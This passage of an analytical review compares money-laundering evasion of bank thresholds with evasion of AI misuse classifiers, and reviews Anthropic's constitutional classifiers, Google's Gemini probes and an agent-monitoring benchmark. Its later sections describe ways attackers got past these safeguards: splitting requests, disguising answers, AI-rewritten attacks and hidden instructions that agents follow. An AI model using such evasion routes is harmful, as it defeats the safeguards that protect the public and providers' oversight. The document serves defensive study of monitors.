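TIGTA reported that 91% of the cases involved legal money (252 of 278, excluding the 23 undetermined cases). Even if all 23 involved criminal money, the share would be 84%. The government kept $17.1 million from the owners in the first row.

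"Legal" here means that TIGTA found no evidence of a crime other than structuring, though TIGTA acknowledges that many of the patterns may indicate tax avoidance. The sample leaves out people the government pursued mainly for other crimes, so a drug dealer who structured deposits might well appear only in the drug statistics. The 91% describes only the people this programme caught.

TIGTA obtained records of interviews with the owners in 229 cases, and in 141 of these the owner knew about the reporting requirement and admitted staying under $10,000 on purpose. The investigators were therefore fairly good at detecting structuring but poor at detecting the crimes the reporting law was meant to uncover, because many people avoid a report for reasons that have little to do with crime. Some owners said they disliked the "hassle" of the forms, and others said that friends or bank staff had advised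 them to keep deposits small.

Some owners had not been avoiding the report. In 54 cases the owner gave what TIGTA considered a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that restricted cash. A café owner whose insurance covers only $10,000 in cash on the premises will go to the bank each time she has nearly that much, so her deposits will look like structuring. In 43 of the 54 cases, TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation.

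Investigators could have interviewed the owners first, but 92% of the interviews took place after the seizure, so the judges who approved the warrants had mostly a list of transactions to go on. The IRS replied that seizing the money first prevents owners from moving it. Of the 235 sets of documents that TIGTA reviewed, 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000. But 29% also listed transactions above $10,000, which someone determined to avoid a report would be unlikely to make.

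In October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing legally earned money in structuring cases, except in exceptional circumstances, and the number of structuring investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year. It later wrote to about 1,860 owners explaining how to ask for their money back. But it rejected TIGTA's conclusion that the $17.1 million should go back to the 231 owners, because the law doesn't require the money to have an illegal source. The IRS is right about the law, but this doesn't answer TIGTA's complaint, which was that seizing legally earned money didn't serve the programme's purpose of disrupting criminal enterprises.

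### Whether learned models escape the problem

A learned model might be harder to evade because it has no single threshold for customers to stay under, but it can still go out of date. Most of the public evidence comes from the Elliptic data set, the bitcoin records on which Lorenz and colleagues tested methods that use no labels.

Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, released a dataset of Bitcoin transactions with Elliptic, a company that analyses cryptocurrency for signs of crime. It contains 203,769 transactions in 49 time steps, about two weeks apart. Elliptic labelled 4,545 as illicit because they came from sources such as scams and ransomware, labelled 42,019 as licit, and left the rest unlabelled. The researchers trained several models on the first 34 steps and tested them on the last 15. A random forest did best, with 96% precision and 67% recall.

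Those averages don't show that every model did poorly after a dark market (an online market for illegal goods) suddenly closed at step 43. Weber and colleagues retrained the random forest after each step, assuming that the correct labels were available immediately, but it still could not reliably find new illicit transactions. A bank that waits months for its investigators' verdicts would probably do worse.

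Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, trained a logistic regression on the same data and found that its score depended heavily on how they tested it. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 0.77 when they mixed all the time steps and tested on a random 30%, but 0.36 when they trained on early steps and tested on later ones. Among the 1% of transactions that the model ranked riskiest, the share that were illicit fell from 82% to 43%.

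Part of this fall occurred because the share of labelled transactions that were illicit dropped from 14.3% in early periods to 5.3% in later ones. Precision tends to fall when illicit transactions are rarer, even if the model is just as good at recognising them.

A more powerful model hardly helped. Gradient-boosted trees scored 0.98 on the random test, which by itself would suggest a large improvement. But on the later steps their weighted error was 7,521 units, against 7,579 for the logistic regression, with a missed case weighted 25 times as heavily as a false alarm.

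Bhatt and Sharma then retrained the logistic regression at every step on the previous ten steps. On average, its errors cost 1.5 to 1.75 times as much as with the best possible alert threshold for each step, depending on the assumed cost of a missed case. Adjusting the threshold to the most recent two to seven steps did not close the gap. But they chose the best thresholds with hindsight, which no bank has and which would find somewhat better thresholds even if nothing had changed. They blame badly set thresholds more than declining accuracy, although their results suggest the model also got worse at ranking transactions.

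A neural network retrained only on recent data can lose its ability to recognise older patterns, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems*, Deprez, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn that launderers could exploit this by rotating between tactics. The worry is sensible, but they did not observe launderers doing this. They also review ways to prevent forgetting, such as keeping some old cases in the training data, though privacy law may limit how long a bank can store them.

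Some models may also learn to recognise particular criminals rather than criminal behaviour. *Who Sent It or How It Moved?* (2026) discusses a detector that Buu and Kim built for Elliptic2, a related data set of groups of linked transactions. The detector achieved an average precision of 0.966, but 97% of the test groups shared at least one participant with the training data. With no participants in common, its average precision was 0.673. A launderer can create new bitcoin addresses at will, so the lower figure is a better guide to how the detector would perform against someone trying to avoid it. Identity checks make it harder to open a new bank account, so a bank can rely more on recognising known offenders.

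### Deliberate evasion and ordinary change

The collapse in model performance after the dark market closed is poor evidence that criminals outsmart learned models, though people often cite it as such. Weber and colleagues trained their models on past records, so nobody in the data could have been reacting to them. Some criminals may have been hiding from the police or from commercial tracking software, but the simplest explanation is that one large source of illicit payments disappeared and the remaining ones looked different. Bhatt and Sharma say that they do not model criminals' responses to enforcement.

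Ordinary changes in behaviour can look like evasion in a bank's data too. When the Danish researchers extended their before-and-after comparison to more than two months, the distributions did differ significantly. They attributed this to the Covid-19 lockdown, which had changed how people spent money. Had they not known about the lockdown, they might have concluded that launderers had discovered the threshold.

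To identify evasion, researchers need something that evaders would respond to and other people would not. Extstock's threshold worked well because it fell at an unusual dollar amount. The admissions to the IRS are direct evidence of intent, but only from people investigators had already selected. Learned models rarely provide similar evidence. Their alerts depend on combinations of many features, so evaders would not all cluster at one visible amount, and each retraining moves the boundary.

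The larger difficulty is that successful evasion produces no alert. Suppose 1,000 customers structure their deposits. A hundred stay just below $10,000, and the bank catches 80 of them. The other 900 spread smaller sums over several banks, and the bank catches 20. The bank will then have records of 100 structurers, 80% of whom stayed just below $10,000, although only 10% of all structurers did. It will underestimate how common structuring is and think structurers are clumsier than they are. Clustering studies avoid part of this problem by counting transactions that nobody flagged, but they also miss the 900 customers who deposit smaller sums.

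*What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) uses ten years of suspicious activity reports to examine what happened when many American cash businesses shut in spring 2020. Reports of structuring rose significantly. The paper attributes this to criminals who had been mixing their cash with these businesses' takings, which gave them a plausible reason for large deposits, and who had to split their deposits once the businesses closed. Honest customers also changed how they used cash that spring, so this explanation may not account for the whole increase. If it accounts for much of the increase, a good deal of criminal cash had been passing through banks as ordinary takings, and earlier counts of structuring had missed it.

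## What formal models predict about adaptation and secrecy

Launderers who evade a bank's rules leave few traces, so researchers can learn only a limited amount by counting them. Some researchers use formal models instead. They assume that people know or can partly guess how a system makes decisions, calculate who would find it worthwhile to change their behaviour, and ask how the designer should respond.

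### A game between a designer and the people it judges

Most of this work builds on *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which begins with an example about school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts how well the child will do at school, so an admissions office could use it to choose pupils. But books are cheap, so parents who learn that the number matters can buy books that nobody reads, and the number stops being a good predictor.

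Hardt and colleagues turn this problem into a game. The designer publishes a rule f, which gives 1 to people it accepts and −1 to people it refuses. Each person may then change their features from x to x′, at a cost of c(x, x′). They choose the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Going from −1 to 1 is a gain of 2, so people change their features only if they can get accepted for less than 2.

The designer plans for this. Suppose a school wants pupils who would score at least 60 without coaching, and every applicant would pay for up to 10 extra marks to get a place. The school should set the pass mark at 70. A pupil who would have scored 55 can't reach it, while one who would have scored 60 can. But the second pupil, who deserved a place anyway, now has to pay for coaching.

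Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) had already studied a similar game in *Adversarial Classification*, using spam filters as their example. In their version only the spammer adapts, while innocent people write emails as before. The spammer alters a message when getting past the filter is worth more than the change costs, but keeps enough of it to still sell something. Dalvi and colleagues assume each side knows the other's costs and gains, which they admit is unlikely in practice.

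### A launderer, a shop and $27,000

Suppose a bank has a single rule that flags any deposit of $10,000 or more. A launderer has $27,000 in cash, and an alert would cost him $500. He can avoid the alert by making three deposits of $9,000. The two extra trips cost $50 each, so he avoids the $500 loss for $100.

An honest shop has the same takings. An alert would cost its owner perhaps $20 in time spent on a phone call, so she deposits everything at once. The rule flags her, and the bank's only alert is about an honest customer.

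The bank could lower its limit. The launderer would pay for nine extra trips ($450) but not for ten, which would cost as much as the alert. To stop him from splitting the money, the limit must be low enough that splitting would take 11 deposits, so it can't be higher than $2,700. At that level the bank would also flag every honest customer who deposits $2,700 at once.

Alternatively, the bank could keep the $10,000 limit and also apply it to each customer's weekly total. The launderer would then have to hold the cash for weeks or find other people to deposit it. If this costs him $600, he is better off accepting the alert.

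| Rule | Cost of evasion | Launderer's choice | Whom the rule flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deposits of $10,000 or more | $100 | Three deposits | The shop |
| Single deposits of $2,700 or more | $500 | One deposit | Both, plus many small businesses |
| Single deposits or weekly totals of $10,000 or more | $600 | One deposit | Both, plus businesses that reach $10,000 over a week |

If a learned model relied on the size of single deposits, the launderer could evade it for the same $100 as a rule written by a person. A learned model that combines many features may be harder to evade, because he may have to change several at once. But ordinary training favours features that predicted laundering in the past, whether or not they are easy to change.

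A launderer will also pay more to avoid an alert that would cost him more. If an alert would cost him $5,000 instead of $500, he would pay $600 to avoid it. Some criminals probably do pay a lot, for instance by running their cash through a real business.

### Features that are costly to change

Checking the weekly total catches the launderer but still flags the shop. To tell the two apart, the bank needs to check something the shop already has and the launderer would have to pay for. Tax records might work. If the launderer had to declare $27,000 of invented sales and pay 10% tax on them, posing as a shop would cost him $2,700.

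Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They roughly estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing each of 15 features. Spammers can easily change the number of words in a review, but removing a web link or phone number may defeat the purpose of posting it. A classifier that used these estimates did better than a support vector machine that did not once spammers adapted even slightly, even when the estimates were substantially wrong. The adaptation was simulated, however, so the test doesn't show that real spammers would behave this way.

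Hardt and colleagues' method works because a designer gains nothing by treating two versions of a message differently if the spammer can switch between them without effort. The designer can therefore rank messages by the effort needed to produce them and accept those above a cut-off. They prove that this gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy, given enough labelled examples, when the effort needed to produce each version doesn't depend on the message the spammer started with.

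With more complicated costs, finding a nearly optimal rule can take an impractical amount of computation. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal rule (one that no small change would improve). These results concern the hardest cases, so a bank may still find a good rule, but it can't count on finding the best one.

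A designer can also make a feature more expensive to fake by checking it. In most earlier models, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) note in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, the designer can only give an easily faked feature less weight or drop it. Lenders and tax offices, however, can also verify what people tell them. If someone who fakes a feature is caught with probability p and then loses Δ, checking adds p × Δ to the expected cost of faking. In the deposit example, a 10% chance of losing $5,000 would add $500 to the $100 the launderer spends on extra trips, bringing the cost to $600, the same as with the weekly total.

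A 1% chance of losing $50,000 would deter him equally well, but it could be much worse for honest people, because checks sometimes lead to false accusations and a larger penalty makes each one more harmful. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an organisation that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties and few checks, whereas someone who cares about everyone's welfare prefers milder penalties and more checks. In their model, welfare is highest when there is just enough checking to deter cheating. In the American structuring seizures, the penalties were severe even though most of the money investigators took was legal.

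### When hiding the rule backfires

In the deposit example, the launderer knows the limit. Hardt and colleagues write that keeping such rules secret is "not a robust solution", because rules can leak and people can gradually work out a hidden rule from repeated visible decisions. However, they accept that some systems may need secrecy to perform well.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when people have to guess the rule used to classify them. It defines the price of opacity as the designer's error rate when the rule is secret minus the error rate when the same rule is public. A positive value means that secrecy increases the designer's errors.

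A nearly correct guess about a secret rule can still have serious consequences. Suppose a lender requires a credit score of 700, and applicants believe the requirement is 690. Very few people naturally score between 690 and 700, but applicants who work to improve their scores will stop at 690, because going further takes more effort, and the lender will refuse all of them. In one of Ghalme and colleagues' simulations, secrecy added about 30 percentage points to the error rate even when people's guesses were almost right.

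They also derive a condition under which secrecy must increase the lender's errors. Let E be the share of applicants whom the lender refuses only because they don't know the rule. The public rule wrongly accepts the unqualified people in this group, so their share of all applicants can't exceed that rule's error rate. If E is more than twice the error rate, most of the group must be qualified, and secrecy causes more mistakes than it prevents. For example, suppose the public rule is wrong about 10% of applicants and E is 25%. At most 10% of applicants are unqualified people whom the lender now rightly refuses, and at least 15% are qualified people whom it now wrongly refuses, so its error rate rises by at least 5 percentage points.

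Ghalme and colleagues then ran simulations using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending platform. When simulated applicants knew the rule, a classifier designed to account for adaptation was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier when nobody adapted (84%). Accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower when applicants had to infer the rule from a few other people's results, and still about 4 points lower when each had seen 4,096 results. When applicants had few results to learn from, the classifier refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved if they had known the rule.

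One simulated applicant would have got a loan if she had not changed her application. Most of her contacts had been refused, so she concluded that she had to change it, and she was refused because of the change. Similarly, the IRS investigated some business owners because they had followed advice to keep their deposits small.

The loan result has two limitations. "Qualified" meant that Prosper had given the request a good risk grade, not that the borrower repaid the loan. The lender in the test also set a demanding standard on the assumption that applicants would know it and adapt, then hid it from them. A lender that could predict applicants' guesses about a hidden rule could choose a more suitable one. The result therefore best supports a warning against hiding a rule designed to be public.

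Secrecy can also cause trouble when the rule keeps changing. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) assume that people can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. The designer keeps improving the rule while people are still adapting to earlier versions, so their behaviour is harder to anticipate. In the worst case, this multiplies the designer's mistakes by up to 1/(1 − γ) in some settings, where γ measures how slowly people forget old rules. If γ is 0.9, that is a factor of ten, but this is a limit for the most unfavourable sequence of people, not a forecast for a typical bank. Any launderers who knew Spar Nord's old threshold could have kept adapting to it in this way after the bank dropped it.

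### When hiding the rule helps

Ghalme and colleagues also found a case where the price of opacity was negative, so the designer did better by keeping the rule secret. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen. One of its examples is equivalent to the following exam.

In one example, a school's applicants have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 200, and only those with at least 190 are qualified. Each extra point costs an applicant one hundredth of what passing is worth, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 100 points to pass. The best public pass mark is 200, but everyone with a true score above 100 can reach it, so the school wrongly passes those between 100 and 190, who make up 45% of all applicants.

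Now suppose that the mark is still 200, but applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 180 and a 10% chance that it is 200:

- Applicants below 180 who pay for extra points aim for 180, so they fail.
- Applicants between 180 and 190 are satisfied with what they believe is a 90% chance of passing. Reaching 200 would cost them more than the other 10% is worth.
- Applicants above 190 need fewer than 10 points, so they pay for them and pass.

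The school no longer makes any mistakes. This works only because applicants are confident about the wrong pass mark, and a school can't normally get them to believe the specific wrong mark this requires.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a single score measures how qualified someone is. Keeping the rule entirely secret never lets through more unqualified people than publishing it, but publishing it minimizes wrongful refusals. For a bank, an unqualified person who gets through is a missed launderer, and a wrongful refusal is a false alert. A bank that worries mainly about missed launderers therefore has a reason to keep its rule secret, even though its honest customers have a reason to want it published.

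However, honest bank customers may gain less from openness than loan applicants do. An applicant who learns a lender's rule can pay off a debt, which is legal and may make them a better borrower. The shop owner who learns about the $10,000 limit can avoid an alert only by splitting her deposits, which is a crime if she does it to avoid the bank's report. Knowing what evidence would settle the bank's doubts would help her more. An honest biologist using an AI model is more like the loan applicant, because she can legitimately explain her purpose or leave out a detail she doesn't need.

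A designer can also reveal part of the rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the designer announce a set of possible rules and secretly choose one. They assume people are cautious and change their features only if doing so would satisfy every rule in the set. In the deposit example, the bank could truthfully announce that its limit is between $2,700 and $10,000. A cautious launderer would need 11 deposits to be safe, so he wouldn't bother to split the money. If the real limit is $10,000, the bank would catch him without flagging honest customers who deposit $5,000.

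A bolder launderer might guess that the limit is close to $10,000, make three deposits and escape. Ambiguity can also be hard on honest people. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that, for a fixed rule, adding more possibilities can only increase the effort qualified people need to make sure they pass. They conclude that something between full disclosure and complete secrecy usually works best.

None of this settles whether rules in general should be public. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a study of ride-hailing, cites work by Wang and colleagues in which disclosure often helps the firm but not necessarily the people it judges. It also points out that these theories don't treat the rule as a text that people can read and act on. AI providers publish such texts when they list prohibited uses. Users can learn from the list what is forbidden, but not exactly what the classifier will flag, so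 the provider has already chosen partial disclosure.

### What a secure system keeps secret

Cryptographers have a stricter standard, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in the 1880s. It requires a system to stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. The key is a random value that the owner can replace if it leaks, without redesigning the system.

A deposit limit makes a poor secret key because there are few sensible values to choose from. The bank can't pick one at random, since a limit of $50,000 would miss too much and a limit of $50 would flag nearly everyone. If the limit leaks, replacing it may make the system less accurate, so a bank that relies on secrecy alone is vulnerable to leaks.

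Random checks come closer to the cryptographers' standard. The bank can announce that it investigates one in ten customers who make repeated deposits just under the limit, as long as nobody can predict which ones. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, describes a related approach in which the designer commits to a probability of using each of several rules, so people know the probabilities but not which rule will be used. Features that are costly to fake also remain useful after they become public. A launderer gains little from knowing that the bank compares deposits with tax records if he still has to pay tax to make the two match.

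Secrecy may still be worth adding to these measures, since it makes evasion harder for anyone who doesn't yet know the rule. This is consistent with the cryptographers' principle, which is an argument only against depending on secrecy.

### How well the assumptions fit banks and AI providers

All these predictions depend on what people pay to change their behaviour, and neither banks nor AI providers know this precisely. If an extra trip costs the launderer $20 instead of $50, he will split his money even with a limit of $2,700, and the bank would have to lower the limit to $1,080 to stop him. The spam test suggests that a designer can tolerate moderate errors in estimating this cost, but a bank that overestimates what a gang must pay to recruit depositors could be wrong by far more.

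Rewording a request to an AI model costs almost nothing. The more important limit may be one that Dalvi and colleagues noticed for spam, where a heavily altered message no longer does its job. Someone who wants a particular dangerous answer can likewise change the request only so far before the answer stops being useful. This suggests that a provider should check the model's answers as well as the requests, because a harmful answer is harder to disguise without making it useless.

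The models also assume that people calculate sensibly, so in them a rule that costs $100 to evade would never catch a launderer who stands to lose $500. Real offenders are often careless, as the Florida arrest and the deposits above $10,000 in many of the IRS cases suggest. Simple rules therefore catch more people than the models predict, but probably not the most capable ones.

Hardt and colleagues also assume that the choice of rule doesn't change the population it applies to. In reality, the launderer can also switch banks. If switching costs him $300, he will do that rather than pay $600 to evade the weekly total or accept an alert that costs him $500. The first bank will see fewer suspicious deposits and may conclude that its new rule deters crime, when the crime has only moved. Users of AI models can also change providers, or run a model on their own machines. One company's stricter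 classifier could therefore make its own records look better without reducing misuse overall.

In the standard model, each person faces one decision. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) replaces this with a series of decisions that can promote or demote someone, and examines how to design them so that a person who plans ahead will rise through honest effort, even though cheating is easier at each step. The prospect of losing future access can also encourage honesty in both banking and AI services. A customer with a long banking history has more to lose from an alert than the $500 in the example, and an AI user may lose an account they rely on. The threat is weaker if the user can easily open another account, which gives providers a reason to look for repeat offenders.

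Repeated decisions also give people more chances to learn what gets flagged. Banks have an advantage because customers seldom find out about alerts. An AI provider that announces each switch to a weaker model needs a classifier that works reasonably well even against people who have a good idea of what it flags.

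## Experiments on classifiers that detect AI misuse

A bank has to search old transactions for traces to learn whether customers can get around its monitoring. An AI developer can find out more directly by paying people to try to get past a classifier, as Anthropic has done several times. Other researchers have tested classifiers on prepared conversations, knowing in advance which ones are harmful.

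### From a written policy to a threshold

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first system of this kind. Staff first write a "constitution", which lists in plain language what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the classifier should block requests about purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of high-school chemistry.

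A language model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse then writes requests and answers for each entry. To get more examples, the researchers translate and reword these, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They also add harmless conversations from outside contractors.

Finally, they train two classifiers on this material. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the main model produces it, and updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word). The system stops the answer as soon as any score reaches the threshold ε, so only the highest score matters:

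block the answer if max(s₁, s₂, ..., s_T) ≥ ε,

where s_t is the score after t tokens. The user may see the start of a harmful answer but not the rest. The drawback is that a long harmless answer gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake than a short one.

The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. For example, refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The study of Rwandan mobile money set its alert threshold in much the same way.

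### Training labels without investigators

In Anthropic's method, a model writes each harmful example to match an entry in the policy, so the label is known before the example is written. This removes one of the main advantages of fixed rules over learned models, because a provider can produce thousands of examples of a kind of misuse that nobody has attempted yet, and new ones whenever the policy changes.

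However, the examples may not resemble what people really send. A pharmacist asking about a toxic drug probably writes differently from a language model imitating one. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised false alarms more often on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and realistic harmless examples matter most for chemists.

Training can also make a classifier flag content that its instructions don't cover. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained openly available models on synthetic conversations. A model trained to recognise cyberattacks also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, although its instructions covered only cyberattacks. When they asked instead whether the user was French, the model still flagged the conversations about cyberattacks. A provider that narrows its written policy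 therefore can't assume that an already trained classifier will follow the new version, whereas a bank can change a fixed rule simply by editing it.

Martin and Roger largely fixed both problems by training the model on general instructions afterwards. They also found that the same tendency to generalise could be useful. Training a model on cyberattacks improved its ability to spot dangerous actions by AI agents about 75% as much as training on such actions directly would have.

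### Why the first generation has four flag rates

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. They set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying. None found a method that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

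But this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Blocking every attack is much easier if the system can also block nearly half of everything else, so the result is weak evidence of how well a usable product would work. A later version, limited to chemical weapons, was far more practical. It cut the success rate of prepared jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased the computation needed by 23.7%.

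Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, also describes a week-long public test of a system designed to block chemical weapons questions. Anthropic counted 339 serious participants, who spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. The system withstood the attacks for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four participants had obtained answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

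Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, present Anthropic's second generation. They rebuilt the first generation for comparison, and their figure for how much it refuses is far below the earlier ones:

| First-generation system | What it blocks | Figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | All four weapon types | About 44% | Traffic refused |
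| Improved version | All four weapon types | About 1.74% | False positives on live traffic |
| Improved version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points | Extra refusals in 5,000 conversations |
| Version rebuilt for the 2026 paper | All four weapon types | 0.073% | Queries refused |

These figures describe different systems, so they can all be right. Much of the drop from 0.38% to 0.073% probably comes from the thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the rebuilt version would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, while the 2025 thresholds were looser. Cunningham and colleagues also counted queries instead of conversations. If each conversation had five queries and each flagged conversation had one flagged query, 0.38% of conversations would be 0.076% of queries.

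The 0.38% figure is also imprecise because it rests on only 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, an increase that Anthropic acknowledges was not statistically significant. If we treat the 19 as a simple count, the true rate could be between about 0.2% and 0.6%.

The second generation's apparent improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt version, the drop is about 32%, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The 32% figure is fairer because both systems cover all four weapon types and both rates are measured per query.

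### A cheap probe in front of a stronger classifier

Further testing of the first-generation classifiers had revealed two general weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that read the answer without the request. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a single classifier that reads both together.

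Disguises also have a drawback for the attacker, because they make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of questions correctly on a difficult science test, but only 49% and 32% under two attacks of this kind. Dalvi and colleagues noticed a similar drawback for spammers who disguise their messages. The gap between the two attacks is worrying, though, because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

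A classifier that reads both sides costs about 50% more to run than the rebuilt first generation. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a probe in front of it. A language model represents each token internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The probe is a logistic regression that uses these activations as its features. Before conversion into a probability, its score is

z_t = w · x_t + b,

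where x_t holds the activations at token t, w the weights and b a constant. During training, the researchers average the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger a flag.

The probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations that the main model already computes. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model.

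Training the probe is harder than the formula suggests, because each label covers a whole exchange. A conversation that starts with ordinary chemistry and ends with a weapon is labeled harmful throughout. The researchers therefore give most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so that it doesn't learn to treat ordinary chemistry as a warning sign. They took the labels from a larger classifier, so the probe learns partly to imitate that classifier, as Rouhollahi's model did with her rules. Labels taken directly from the synthetic data worked about as well.

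If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to the stronger classifier and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Anthropic ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users. But the stronger classifier can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe misses, just as a model that ranks a bank's alerts can't catch a suspicious transaction that never triggered an alert.

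Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. The paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused, and does not report how many of the refused queries were harmful.

For each system, Cunningham and colleagues also counted serious bypasses, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

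| System | Relative computing cost | Test queries | Serious bypasses | Bypasses per million queries | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

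The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the single classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It has a slightly higher refusal rate than the two systems before it, although the three systems guarded different models at different times.

The evidence that the final system is the most robust is weaker. Testers found one serious bypass in 1,736 hours. If the system were only as robust as the rebuilt first generation, they would have found about 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 bypasses in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. This supports reading both sides of an exchange more than it supports adding the probe.

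A bounty programme also may not attract the best attackers. Expert testers outside the programme put in a lot of effort and used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table.

### Google's probes and very long requests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for cyberattacks in requests to Google's Gemini models. The probes read only the request. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks and the short harmless questions that resemble them. Google therefore relied less on synthetic labels than Anthropic did, though it generated the longer conversations artificially.

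The probes performed poorly on very long inputs, such as a request attached to several large collections of code. Suppose a request has 10,000 tokens, of which 20 consecutive tokens are harmful and score 10 each, while the rest score −1. A probe that averages over the whole request gives it about −0.98 and does not flag it, but a probe that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens gives it 10 and flags it.

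In the tests, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of very long attacks. The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further study, which scores a request by its most suspicious ten-token stretch, missed 3%. This approach can also produce many false alarms, because a long harmless request contains many stretches that might look suspicious. One design that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of long harmless requests.

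Their chosen probe did about as well as a full language model on short attacks, but worse on attacks that developed gradually or that another AI model had rewritten:

| Error | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged harmless short security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed very long attacks | 3.0% | 6.1% |
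| Missed attacks that developed over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks rewritten by an AI model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with the language model, using the probe to classify clear cases and the language model to classify uncertain ones. When about 8% of requests went to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

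They chose the probe's threshold by weighting the false alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the miss rate on attacks. Because attacks are rare, this still treats a missed attack as much worse than a false alarm. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, an extra percentage point of false alarms affects about 100,000 times as many requests as an extra percentage point of misses. Weighting it only ten times as heavily therefore treats one missed attack as about 10,000 times as bad as one false alarm.

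The rewritten attacks are this study's closest test of adaptation, and the results are discouraging. An AI model given one attempt at each attack did about as well as a more complicated method that learned from failures. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Even so, their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed.

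### Flagging harm at the right moment

A classifier can recognise a harmful conversation and still flag it at the wrong moment. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this at Oxford with about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending emails and running programs. In some transcripts, the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent, as people split bank deposits to avoid triggering a report. In others, the agent reads an email or web page containing a hidden instruction and follows it.

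The experiments compared 17 monitor set-ups, most of them general language models instructed to rate how suspicious each step was. The overall measure was the AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful transcript a higher score than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The best monitors that judged the agent's actions scored about 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on hidden instructions. A monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation did just as well on split tasks but scored only 0.52 on hidden instructions, a weakness that a provider would have missed by testing it on split tasks alone.

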